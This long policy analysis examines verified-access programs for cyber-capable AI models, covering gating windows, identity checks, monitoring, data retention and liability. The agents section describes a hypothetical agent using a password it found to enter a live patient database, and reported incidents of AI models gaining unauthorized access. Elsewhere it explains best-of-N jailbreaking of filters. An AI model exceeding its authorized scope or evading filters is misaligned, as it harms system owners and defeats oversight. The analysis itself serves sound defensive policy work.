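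This example uses invented values for a six-month period. Sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a rate of 2 per year and would do 40 units of harm. Opportunistic attackers find none and would do 30 units. Defenders outside the program find substitutes at a rate of 0.7 per year, and all defenders together could prevent 100 units of harm. The company runs the model on its own servers and could restrict access again, so I is zero.

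| Group | Chance of still having no substitute | Effect of opening the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 37% | 14.7 more harm |
| Opportunistic attackers | 100% | 30 more harm |
| Excluded defenders, if the program covers half of the protection | 70% | 35.2 less harm |
| Excluded defenders, if it covers a fifth | 70% | 56.4 less harm |

If half of the protection is covered, opening the gate would add 44.7 units of harm and prevent 35.2, so the company should keep it closed. If only a fifth is covered, opening it would still add 44.7 units but would prevent 56.4, so keeping it closed does more harm than good. The break-even point is about 37% coverage, with the same model and attackers.

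The share refers to protection, so even a program as small as Glasswing can cover a lot if its members maintain widely used software.

Defenders outside a program can turn to open-weight models too. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai promoted GLM-5.3 partly by arguing that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced tools. But a model that anyone can download may still be hard to run. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which rules out most small hospitals unless they rent the model from someone else.

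### The chance of a real head start

Commey also works out how likely a temporary window is to succeed. Selected defenders must put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ (mu) and the window lasts τ (tau) years, the probability is

P = μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)·τ))

In Commey's illustrative baseline, defenders take about five months on average to deploy protection (μ = 2.5), and attackers take about a year to find a substitute (λ_S = 0.95). A 168-day window then gives defenders about a 58% chance of deploying protection before the window closes or attackers find a substitute. If attackers also need only about five months, which is close to the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, that chance falls to 45%, and it would be only 50% even if the window never closed. Beyond a certain point, speeding up repairs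 helps defenders more than extending restricted access.

Landolt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They varied each skill in their game and found that the defender's success at testing and writing patches had the most influence on attacks. To get more from its head start, a company should therefore help its partners fix flaws as well as find them.

In Commey's larger simulation, no policy came out best in a majority of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions tested. Open weights with default safeguards came out best in 43.6%, a temporary window for defenders in 31.3%, lasting controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares depend on the assumptions Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access came out best in 32.3% of combinations when Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, and in 7.7% with a narrower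 range. It also did much better when opportunistic misuse was assumed to be more common, coming out best in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of that range and 38.2% in the highest.

### When to relax a gate

In Landolt and colleagues' game, the laboratory's payoff falls if the window lasts longer than 24 weeks, because losses from delay keep growing. Their result therefore supports only a temporary restriction. Commey would tie a temporary window to milestones such as tested patches and coverage of open-source libraries. Commey also lists events that should reopen a decision to restrict access: new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that users have removed a model's safeguards, and defenders' failure to deploy promised fixes.

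The arrival of comparable open weights is probably the most important of these, but it doesn't always justify opening the gate. Suppose a model like GLM-5.3 appears in the invented example with half of the protection covered. Only 5% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of opportunistic ones would then lack a substitute, along with 60% of the excluded defenders, who have trouble running the model. Opening the gate would add 17 units of harm and prevent 30, so the company should open it. If the excluded defenders adopted the open model more readily and only 30% still lacked a substitute, opening the gate would prevent just 15 units while still adding 17. Keeping it closed would then be slightly better, though much less would depend on it.

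A company can apply this test to each ability separately. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks already does so by not counting help that every scanner can give. Similarly, the case for restricting exploit writing at Mythos Preview's level weakened once GLM-5.3 was available. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Cyber can do things that open models may not match for months. The company could open the older ability to everyone and limit the newer one to vetted defenders, to keep them some months ahead.

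Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 to selected partners for a much shorter period, two weeks. That gave them time to test the model, but in Landolt and colleagues' game, even a defender with Mythos Preview needs about ten weeks to find one flaw and ship a patch. Z.ai also can't take the weights back if the fixes come late. OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on their own servers, so they can loosen restrictions for a trial period, watch what users do and restore the restrictions. They therefore need less certainty before they start.

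Restrictions on biological capabilities need to last longer than those on cybersecurity capabilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported findings by the nonprofit SaferAI that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biological tasks and refused none of the dual-use biology requests in the test. A few months may be enough to patch a browser, but to protect people from a new virus, public-health agencies would have to develop, test and distribute a vaccine or treatment. If biology restrictions lasted only as long as cybersecurity ones, they could end long before that work was finished.

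## Can a provider verify who a user is and what they intend?

A head start for defenders is of little use if the provider can't tell who they are. In the earlier worked example, the case for exempting verified users from a filter rested on the assumption that they sent only 10% of the malicious requests. Whether a real program gets close to that figure depends on what its checks can establish about users.

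A provider would like to know that an applicant is a real person, still controls the account, does the work they describe, and means no harm. Good evidence for one can be worthless for another. A testing certificate, for example, doesn't show who typed a particular prompt.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Government ID and live selfie | A real person with this name opened the account | Their profession, and who uses the account later |
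| Hardware-backed passkey | Whoever signs in holds the registered key | Whether the owner lent it to someone |
| Business registration | A company with this name exists | What it does, and whether the applicant speaks for it |
| Professional certificate | The holder once passed an exam or audit | Their current job |
| Credit for a reported flaw | The finder disclosed at least one real flaw | What they will do with the next one |
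| Past conduct on the account | The user hasn't set off the provider's monitors | What they do elsewhere, and what they will do tomorrow |

Nothing in the table proves that someone means no harm. Credits and past conduct come closest, because they record what a person did when they could have done something worse.

### A real person

Anthropic asks applicants to have their original identity document and a phone ready for a live selfie, according to *Identity verification on Claude*. The document links the account to a name in government records, and the selfie links the document to the person at the camera. Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots, student cards, temporary paper IDs and digital IDs such as mobile driver's licenses. OpenAI says common reasons for a failed check include an altered document and an ID photo that doesn't match the selfie.

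An ID check also limits how many accounts one person can verify. The trade publication Biometric Update reported that under OpenAI's 2025 rules for developers, one ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. A developer who lost an account for misuse couldn't use the same passport to verify another organization until the 90 days had passed.

False documents are the obvious weakness of identity checks, and AI has made convincing fakes cheaper. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists high-quality deepfakes among the tools AI now gives attackers. Deepfakes are a concern for any check that compares a user's face on screen with the photo on an ID card.

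Providers can also make mistakes. After discovering a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts, presumably including some whose owners had done everything it asked. It apologized and invited the owners to apply again under the current rules.

### The same person later

Identity checks happen once, but a thief can take over an account at any time afterward. GAO describes a February 2026 attack in which someone with little skill used commercial AI services and passwords stolen in earlier incidents to break into devices. The devices had weak passwords and no second login step. If a verified account were protected the same way, anyone who bought its password would gain its privileges.

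To check who is logging in, OpenAI uses a passkey stored on a physical device. When the user registers, the device creates two linked keys, keeps the private one and gives OpenAI the public one. At each login OpenAI sends a new challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and OpenAI checks the signature. The private key never leaves the device, so a thief who tricks the user with a fake login page gets nothing to reuse.

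OpenAI moved toward this rule in stages. It first announced a start date of June 1, 2026, for individuals using its most permissive models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave September 1 as the date for individual members of the program. OpenAI's current guide gives existing members until October 1 to comply.

OpenAI doesn't accept a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager. The physical key must have a current certification under FIDO2, an industry standard for logins, and must identify its model to OpenAI with a signed message during setup. OpenAI then switches off passwords and text-message codes for the account. Someone who loses every sign-in method can start recovery with a saved recovery key and wait 48 hours, but support staff can't let them in. This prevents an impostor from talking an employee into resetting the account,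 but it also means that an honest researcher who loses the recovery key as well may lose the account for good.

For organizations, both companies rely more on the customer's word. OpenAI has let them attest that their own login system resists phishing. Anthropic asks Defense Access organizations to attest to multi-factor login and to replace their software's API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, it will require phishing-resistant login and stop accepting long-lived keys. Red Team applicants must also attest to background checks on staff, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic. Anthropic's software can enforce the rule on keys but can't verify whether a firm ran the background checks.

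A passkey still proves only that someone has the key. A member can share it with a friend or sell access to the account, and the login will look normal.

### The work they describe

Anthropic and OpenAI have different requirements for individuals, and Anthropic asks much more of organizations that want to do offensive work.

| Applicant | Proof of identity | Proof of work |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, Anthropic Defense Access | Physical government photo ID; possibly a live selfie | A description of their security work |
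| In-house red team, Anthropic Red Team Access | The organization's legal name, address and registration number; ID of the person applying | Proof of a security program; the team's name, lead and size; confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance; plus certificates, public work or a redacted test report |
| Small testing firm without a recognized accreditation, Anthropic Red Team Access | Same as for an in-house team | Registration at least a year old; public information about its services; two certified testers; a recent redacted contract, report or client reference |
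| Individual, OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Government ID check; age 18 or over | Intended use and other signals of trust |

An individual applying to OpenAI also needs a paid plan and a hardware key. Biometric Update reports that OpenAI considers other signals too, including the health of the applicant's device.

For individuals, both companies check identity much more thoroughly than occupation. A person with a valid passport can claim a security job they don't have, and Anthropic's published requirements for Defense Access don't include a certificate that would disprove the claim. The limits on that tier, described earlier, make this less of a concern.

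For the offensive tier, Anthropic looks for evidence that the applicant doesn't control. An in-house team can prove its security program with a current ISO 27001 certificate, which shows that an outside auditor examined how the organization manages security, or with a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. Anthropic prefers links to public registries and certification directories and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. The name on the evidence has to match the applicant's.

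Some of these requirements are harder to fake than others. A year-old registration rules out a company set up last month to get access, but many older companies do no security work. Client references and redacted reports are more informative, since someone outside the firm had to hire it. Established testing firms have an easier route and can use one recent CVE credit in the firm's own name, though this doesn't guarantee approval. Such a credit used to be good evidence of skill, but it probably takes less expertise to earn one after a year in which AI models found thousands of flaws. It still shows that the firm reported a flaw instead of keeping it to itself.

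### Intent

A working penetration tester can pass every check above and still plan to steal from a client. Better document checks would not catch them, because their documents are genuine.

Suppose 100 malicious people apply to a program. Ninety of them have no security job and rely on false or borrowed credentials, and the checks stop 90% of these. The other ten are real professionals with valid credentials, and all of them pass. The program admits 19 malicious users: nine impostors and ten insiders. Even with a perfect detector of false credentials, it would still admit the ten insiders. After that point, more paperwork would mostly burden honest applicants.

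Anthropic requires red teams to promise that someone with authority will approve each test in advance. A team that breaks this promise can't later call the attack a misunderstanding. But Anthropic can't check the promise when the team applies, because the tests haven't happened yet.

Past conduct could reveal something about intent, but a new applicant has no record with the provider, and a patient attacker can build a clean one. Conduct becomes more useful after approval, when the provider can compare what users do with what they said they would do.

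OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its identity and use-case checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and presents them as an addition to the company's other safeguards. This is the right way to see them, because an identity check makes misuse harder and gives the provider a name to pursue afterward, which should discourage some people who would have tried it anonymously.

### The unauthorized access to Mythos

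In April 2026 a group of outsiders started using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026), which drew on reporting by Bloomberg, says they got in through Anthropic's system for outside vendors. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that the group had partly guessed where to find the model. Nothing in the press reports suggests that they forged an ID.

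The group met in a private Discord channel where members collect information about unreleased models. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* reports that the group had also accessed other Anthropic models. Its members showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and they still had access when Bloomberg published the story two weeks later. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was investigating and had told reporters it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond the vendor's environment.

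The group apparently did no harm. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group had used Mythos regularly but not for cybersecurity. That account came from an unnamed person familiar with the matter, so it provides limited reassurance. A criminal group with the same access could have misused the model for two weeks.

Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners carefully, but this did not prevent the leak, which ran through a vendor that helped with model development. The vendor's employee may well have been who they claimed to be. A company that approves an organization also trusts its staff, its contractors and whoever set up its computers, most of whom the company has never checked.

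David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A rough calculation supports the general point. If each of n people independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is

P = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 2.5% for 25 people, the limit in Anthropic's Specialized tier. It is about 7% for the 75 seats of Red Team Access and above 99% for 5,000 people. Seat limits therefore reduce the risk at each firm, but 70 firms with all 75 seats filled would bring the total back above 5,000 people. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that leaks are independent. Real leaks aren't, since one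 badly configured system can expose everyone's access at once.

Lindner went further and concluded that if a random online forum could breach the model, China must already have done so. That doesn't follow. A state has more resources than a group of hobbyists, but this group included a contractor's employee, so its success is weak evidence that anyone else has succeeded.

### What banking and DNA synthesis can teach

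Know-your-customer rules are much older in finance, and political scientists have tested whether firms follow them. Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 fictitious consultants, some with obviously risky profiles, and emailed over 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. In more than 7,400 emails, they asked for shell companies, which exist only on paper and can hide their real owners. International rules required the firms to collect notarized identity documents and to check risky customers more closely. In 48% of the replies, the firms failed to comply with the identification rules. The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021. Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) report over 12,000 requests across the two rounds.

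The 48% figure doesn't show how often an AI company's identity check fails, because the experiment measured whether firms asked for documents, and a verified-access program asks every applicant automatically. Many of the firms were also small businesses that could lose a sale to a competitor that asked fewer questions, whereas the few well-known AI companies have more to lose from a scandal.

The result is more informative about a market with many sellers. If a customer gets replies from five firms, and each has an independent 48% chance of breaking the rules, there is a 96% chance that at least one will. Attackers can likewise shop around for AI models.

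In *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman went on to test the world's internationally connected banks. They formed real shell companies and used them to ask for accounts. Some of the companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked innocent. Banks are supposed to scale their scrutiny to the risk, as AI providers do with their tiers. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reported in *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) that banks and other financial firms still accepted customers who looked risky. Banks have trained compliance staff and face fines for lapses. If they often fail to act on warning signs, AI companies that began checking users in 2025 should expect to miss some too.

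AI companies could also use the researchers' method. With the provider's consent, an outside team could apply to a verified-access program under invented identities and count how many are approved at each tier. This would replace the guess about impostors in the earlier worked example with a measurement, but it wouldn't detect a professional with genuine credentials who intends harm.

DNA synthesis is a closer parallel to the biology programs. DNA suppliers screen each customer, and they also screen the ordered sequence, roughly as a safety classifier screens a prompt. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported a test, coordinated with the FBI, in which they ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, 36 of which shipped them.

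Because the researchers had disguised the sequences, the test mostly measured how well suppliers screen orders. It doesn't show how often customer checks fail when the supplier knows an order is dangerous. But it is a reason not to rely on customer checks to catch what screening misses, since a supplier that sees nothing unusual in an order has little reason to investigate the buyer. An AI provider that asks for credentials only when a classifier flags a request has the same weakness.

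DNA suppliers also have some advantages over AI companies. They ship a physical product to an address and can take days to look into an order, whereas an AI model answers in seconds and needs no delivery address. But an AI provider can watch a user's later requests, while a supplier can't see what happens to the DNA after it ships. Biology programs have few established practices to copy from either field. Marshall and colleagues found little guidance on controlled access for verified researchers, because most policies assume that a model is either public or private.

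### What users give up

Anthropic and OpenAI both use the verification company Persona to check individuals. For Anthropic, Persona collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic doesn't copy the images to its own systems, but it sets how long Persona keeps them and can view the records when needed, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train models on the data or share it for marketing, but it will hand data over when the law requires.

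This arrangement keeps passports out of the AI companies' own databases but concentrates them in another company's. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that a breach at a customer-support contractor might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them in to appeal a decision about their age. The contractor wasn't Persona, but the breach shows how thieves can get an ID photo that someone supplied for one narrow purpose. The photo shows the person's face, which they can't replace as they could a stolen password or, with some trouble, a passport.

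A leak from a cyber program would also be worse than a leak from an ordinary website. An attacker with a list of approved users would know whom to target for access to the least restricted models. Users' prompts are even more sensitive, because they may describe flaws that nobody has patched. Anthropic normally requires members of its program to accept data retention, and Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention either. The stored records can connect a researcher's legal name to an unpublished vulnerability in someone else's software.

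Some researchers therefore can no longer work anonymously. A bug hunter who publishes under a pseudonym, perhaps because a vendor once threatened to sue, can't get either company's individual access without showing an ID. Someone who investigates a government's spyware has a stronger reason to keep their name out of any database that a court can reach. Both can still use the public models, but the classifiers there may block the work they want to do.

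### Proving a qualification without a name

Cryptographers can partly solve the problem of verifying a user's qualifications without identifying them by using a zero-knowledge proof. A body that certifies penetration testers could check a person's identity and exam result once, then sign a digital credential that the person keeps on their own device. When the tester applies for access, the device proves that it holds a valid signature on the statement "this person passed the exam", without revealing the tester's name or the signature itself. OpenAI's hardware keys already do something loosely similar when they prove to OpenAI which model of key they are, because that reveals nothing about the owner.

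The provider also has to stop a banned user from coming back under a new pseudonym. The credential can contain a secret number s, from which the device computes a tag for each provider p:

t = H(s, p)

H is a one-way function, so nobody can work back from the tag to the secret. A tester always has the same tag at Anthropic, so a banned tester can't return under a new one. The tester has a different tag at OpenAI, and the two companies can't match the two tags. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed a related scheme called "personhood credentials", which would show that an account belongs to a real person and limit each person to one credential from each issuer.

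Such a credential could support the claims about personhood and occupation about as well as the issuer's own checks. Storing it on a hardware key would protect it from theft. The credential would not show what its owner intends, and the owner could still lend it out, though the tag would let the provider suspend everyone using it.

Users could also be identified without anyone breaking the cryptography. If only a few hundred people hold a certificate, and one of them spends a month asking about the firmware of a particular pacemaker, colleagues could probably guess who it is. A credit card payment would reveal the name directly. If a user attacks a hospital, the police will want a name rather than a tag. The issuer could keep a sealed record of names and open it only under a court order, but that would recreate a database of names, held by a certification body that may protect it less well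 than Persona does.

To accept certificates without names, Anthropic would have to change its rule against digital IDs and its requirement that the name on a certificate match the applicant's. Certifying bodies would also have to start issuing credentials in this form. Defense Access would be the sensible place to try them, because the safeguards there still block most offensive work and Anthropic already admits individuals on little more than an ID and their own description of what they do. Anthropic might learn more about an applicant's work from a certificate without a name than from a passport.

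## Who is answerable for what an approved user does?

A provider can learn something about an applicant from a passport or certificate, but misuse happens after approval. In May, OpenAI published a demonstration of what an approved user could get from GPT-5.5-Cyber. The request was to use a known exploit to run a command at a live web address. GPT-5.5 with relaxed filters offered only a defensive check, but GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a tool for attacking the address and tried it on a local test server. Nothing in the request showed that the owner of the address had agreed to an attack.

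Verifying users' names discourages misuse only if users expect someone to notice it, and it helps investigators only if they can connect a name to a record of what the user did. In the earlier worked example, exempting verified users from the filter increased misuse unless the provider also monitored their accounts.

### From a stored prompt to a closed account

Anthropic's 30-day storage rule lets its systems compare requests with each other. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one works. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of getting past a filter, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 78% chance of at least one success. A filter that checks each request separately may find little wrong with any of them, but anyone who compares them will notice that all 300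 are variations of the same question.

Patterns of use are harder to interpret when the user is a professional. In a briefing covered in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's Aleah Houze described a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. The user could be preparing an attack or doing routine work as a penetration tester.

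The provider has to compare an approved user's activity with the work they described when they applied. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a September email to a customer, limited the approval to the uses described in the application. A vague application makes this comparison difficult, because almost any request might fit it.

By default, no Anthropic employee can open stored conversations, but when an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may get access to it. Anthropic records each use of this access in a log the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic says Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, doesn't yet support human review, so it has restricted the verification program there.

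Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. Many victims take longer than that to discover a break-in. If a hospital traced an attack to an approved account after two months, the prompts would probably be gone unless Anthropic's systems had flagged them.

If reviewers confirm misuse, the provider can narrow or end the user's access. Anthropic reserves this decision to its "sole discretion". Users can also lose access without misusing the model. According to OpenAI, individuals can lose Daybreak approval if they turn off their account's extra security or no longer have a qualifying hardware key.

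OpenAI also publishes examples of enforcement. Nimmo (2025) reported that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 for breaking its rules, and that it bans accounts and sometimes shares what it learns with partners. In one case, OpenAI disabled the accounts of Korean-language malware developers. Many of their requests, such as help with browser extensions and cryptocurrency tools, could have come from honest programmers. These cases show that OpenAI can act on patterns of dual-use requests, but not how well it monitors approved users.

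Providers have few clear duties to report misuse to the authorities. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes only one type of report as legally required, for apparent child sexual abuse material. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but its definition of these incidents centers on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. It would probably not cover an approved tester who steals customer records. Whether the police hear about such a theft depends largely on whether the provider chooses to report it and whether the victim notices.

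In biology, a provider's records also cover less of the relevant activity. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares warn in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) that insiders can bypass verification, authorization and monitoring. An approved scientist can ask an ordinary question and misuse the answer in the laboratory, where only the laboratory's own oversight could detect the misuse.

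### When the provider keeps no records

Zero data retention breaks this chain at the start, because the provider can filter each request as it arrives but can't compare it with earlier requests or show it to a reviewer later. OpenAI warned in April that access to its permissive models might come with limits for "no-visibility uses" such as zero data retention. It was especially concerned about customers who reach its models through other companies' platforms, where it may know less about the user and the purpose of a request.

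Anthropic initially excluded organizations with zero data retention, according to its application form, *Cyber Use Case*. It has since exempted some of them from its retention rule. Anthropic wrote in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that it expected the rule to be unpopular and to threaten its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt similar rules.

OpenAI announced an alternative, Private Safety Processing, a week later. Anthropic then announced its own scheme in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Both companies want automated systems to look for patterns in data that the customer controls.

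| | Anthropic's default | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing with zero data retention (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | With Anthropic or the cloud company that runs the model | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | On infrastructure the customer controls |
| Who can read flagged content | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
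| What the provider's staff see | The flagged content | No content, if the customer chooses fully automated review | The category and severity of the alert |

Anthropic planned to make its scheme broadly available in the fall, but its current guide for applicants describes general availability as still to come. OpenAI's rules already include its scheme and generally require it for GPT-6 Cyber projects that use zero data retention.

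Customer review works best when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if someone has stolen an employee's login or if an employee is misusing the model. But a dishonest firm would be reviewing evidence against itself, and even an honest one might prefer to keep an embarrassing incident quiet. OpenAI can still act on its alert, but it may have to decide whether to suspend a hospital's security team without reading what the team wrote. The hospital can share the content to clear itself if its confidentiality duties allow it.

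A law firm would face this problem after a break-in on its document server. Its security team would want Mythos to examine the malware and the server's logs, which would contain client names and parts of privileged documents. Under its default rule, Anthropic would store all of this for 30 days. Questions about malware could easily trigger a flag, and Anthropic's reviewers might then read material the firm has promised to keep secret.

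The firm can ask for an exemption, which would allow zero data retention because the firm is protecting its own systems. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the exemption as temporary, and Anthropic can withdraw it, including for misuse. Without an exemption, the firm could send the malware to Mythos and leave out the logs. Under the planned scheme, any flags would go to the firm's own staff, who already have to protect client secrets.

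The penetration-testing firm from the earlier example has a harder problem, because Anthropic's exemption covers internal use and apparently wouldn't extend to the test of the hospital's portal. The firm would have to get the hospital to accept storage of the prompts, or remove anything confidential before using Claude. The exemption is therefore least useful to firms whose work involves handling clients' confidential information.

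### What approved organizations take on

Providers also pass much of the supervision to their customers. Anthropic's rules on seats, workspaces and keys, described earlier, help limit who can use the relaxed model and establish afterward who did what.

| Requirement | How it helps | What the provider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Named team and limited seats | Narrows down who could have sent a request | The number of seats, but not whether colleagues share a login |
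| Separate workspaces | Keep client and everyday traffic away from relaxed safeguards | The settings, but not the purpose of every task |
| Expiring keys | Limit how long a thief can use a stolen key | The expiry date |
| Background checks, managed devices and network limits | Reduce the risk from insiders, malware and stray connections | Mainly the customer's word |
| Authorization before each test | Shows who allowed the attack | The customer's promise, unless it later produces the document |

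OpenAI has similar requirements. Daybreak Red customers must make employees log in through the company's own sign-on system, and by default GPT-6 Cyber accepts software requests only from approved network addresses. OpenAI also tells new customers to name the person who will run the first task and the person who will review it.

An engineer writing in TechRadar argues that admission to a restricted program shouldn't reassure a company, because the provider has judged only whether to let it in. The company still has to decide which code, logs and tools to connect to the model. The engineer recommends giving one person the authority to cut off access without convening a committee, and keeping logs where the model can't change them. This is sensible for a system that can do damage for hours while managers settle who is responsible for it.

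A customer's duties to the provider can conflict with its duties to others. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reported that Anthropic had freed Glasswing partners to share their findings with regulators and industry peers. Smaller banks outside the project depended on partners such as JPMorganChase to warn them about flaws in shared software. Representative Josh Gottheimer argued that no contract should prevent an organization from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

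### Why client work needs separate approval

In the managed service described earlier, only the testing firm's staff write prompts. If the firm instead sold a chatbot that ran on its approved account, anyone who bought a subscription could ask for an exploit. The firm's verification would then cover people neither the firm nor Anthropic had checked.

Anthropic calls such a chatbot an unconstrained product and doesn't yet accept applications for one. Constrained products fall between these cases. An example is a scanner that customers can start but can't direct, and whose raw output they never see. In October Anthropic took only expressions of interest in constrained products, but it now accepts applications for defensive ones if data retention is on. As with managed services, a company officer must sign off, which gives Anthropic a named person to hold to the firm's commitments.

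OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its partner program. Partners can keep their own trained staff "hands-on-keyboard" and give customers the results, or they can build the model into products that perform narrow tasks and return selected outputs.

A constrained product can still help an attacker. Someone who has stolen a company's source code could upload it to a scanner and get a list of flaws without writing a prompt. The seller therefore also has to check that customers have the right to scan what they submit.

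### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Much of this work now involves agents, which use tools and choose their next steps with little supervision. Suppose the testing firm tells an agent to attack a copy of the hospital's patient portal. The agent finds a password in the copy's settings and uses it to enter the live patient database. Nobody at the firm asked for this, and the hospital had authorized an attack only on the copy.

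On July 30, Anthropic reported three similar accidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. It is unclear from the public summary whether they happened inside or outside such programs. Anthropic planned an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Under OpenAI's rules, the firm would be responsible. Users are responsible for staying within the approved scope, and the ban on exceeding authorization applies even without malicious intent. This rule makes sense because the firm chooses the agent's tools and passwords and can restrict its network. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* reports that OpenAI recommends isolated environments. If the firm had blocked every address except the copy's, the stolen password would have been useless.

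The engineer in TechRadar would go further and have a separate policy system approve each action, so that the model never decides what it is allowed to do. But the firm can't inspect how the provider trained the model, and it may not know about dangerous tendencies the provider has seen in testing. If the agent defeated a properly configured barrier or continued after a tester told it to stop, the provider should bear more of the responsibility. To establish what happened, investigators would need the tester's instructions, the agent's actions and the network settings. Under zero data retention, the firm would hold most of that evidence, and it has an interest in the outcome.

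### Who could be liable in law

The program terms divide responsibility between the provider and its customer, but a victim who never signed them can sue either one.

**The user.** Approval from an AI company doesn't give anyone permission to enter someone else's computer. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, lists the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the EU's directive on attacks against information systems among the laws relevant to OpenAI's policy. A tester who uses Claude to steal data can face the same criminal charges as anyone else who steals data. The case is harder when a runaway agent enters a live database that the tester never meant to enter, since the US act generally requires intentional access.

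In the United States, employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, though less often for crimes they commit for their own ends. A victim could also claim that the firm was negligent in giving an AI agent an open network connection. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but the victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

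Whether **the provider** is answerable is the least settled question. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows some victims to sue, but it excludes claims for the negligent design of software. Other laws might still apply. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by offering the attackers the same services as everyone else. A verified-access provider chose the customer and relaxed the safeguards, so a victim might argue that it did more than offer a general service, especially if it had ignored flags. The provider could answer that its checks show it took care.

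The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product, will apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Individuals can claim for some kinds of harm, including injury and damage to personal property, but companies can't. A patient hurt by a hospital outage might have a claim even though the hospital would not. The patient would have to show that the model was defective, which would be difficult if it only wrote the exploit that a verified tester requested. The patient's case would be stronger if the model was acting as an agent and ignored an order to stop.

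Contracts can shift the cost afterward. According to ConductAtlas' *Customer Indemnification of Anthropic*, the company's commercial terms require customers to indemnify it, or cover its losses, for certain claims. The hospital could still sue Anthropic, which might then try to recover the money from the testing firm. If the damages were $50 million and the twelve-person firm had $5 million in insurance, Anthropic would recover far less than the clause entitled it to. Anthropic's terms also give customers ownership of the model's outputs, but owning an exploit doesn't determine who is liable for its use.

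### What providers disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI have given round numbers for the size of their programs. Their applicant guides cover how users can gain and lose access, but don't include counts of approvals, rejections or removals. OpenAI's threat reports cover misuse across its services, so readers can't tell from them how often approved users cause harm.

An outside auditor would need more detailed figures:

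| Figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Applications and approvals in each tier | How selective the checks are, and how many users the other figures should be compared with |
| Removals by reason | How many users lost access for misuse rather than a missing security key or the provider's own mistake |
| Flags, human reviews and time until action | Whether anyone acts on the records |
| Misuse that victims or police reported first | What the monitors missed |
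| Accounts whose content the provider can't read | How much of the program depends on customers' own reviews |

Ten removals for misuse would be 10% of a program with 100 users but only 0.1% of one with 10,000. Even the lower rate could mean either that users are honest or that the monitors miss most misuse. An auditor could distinguish these explanations by comparing two independent lists of cases. If the provider's monitors find n₁ cases, outsiders report n₂, and m cases appear on both lists, the estimated total is

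N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If monitors find 20 cases, outsiders find 10 and 5 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40, so the monitors caught about half. The true total would probably be higher, because conspicuous attacks are more likely to appear on both lists and quiet ones on neither.

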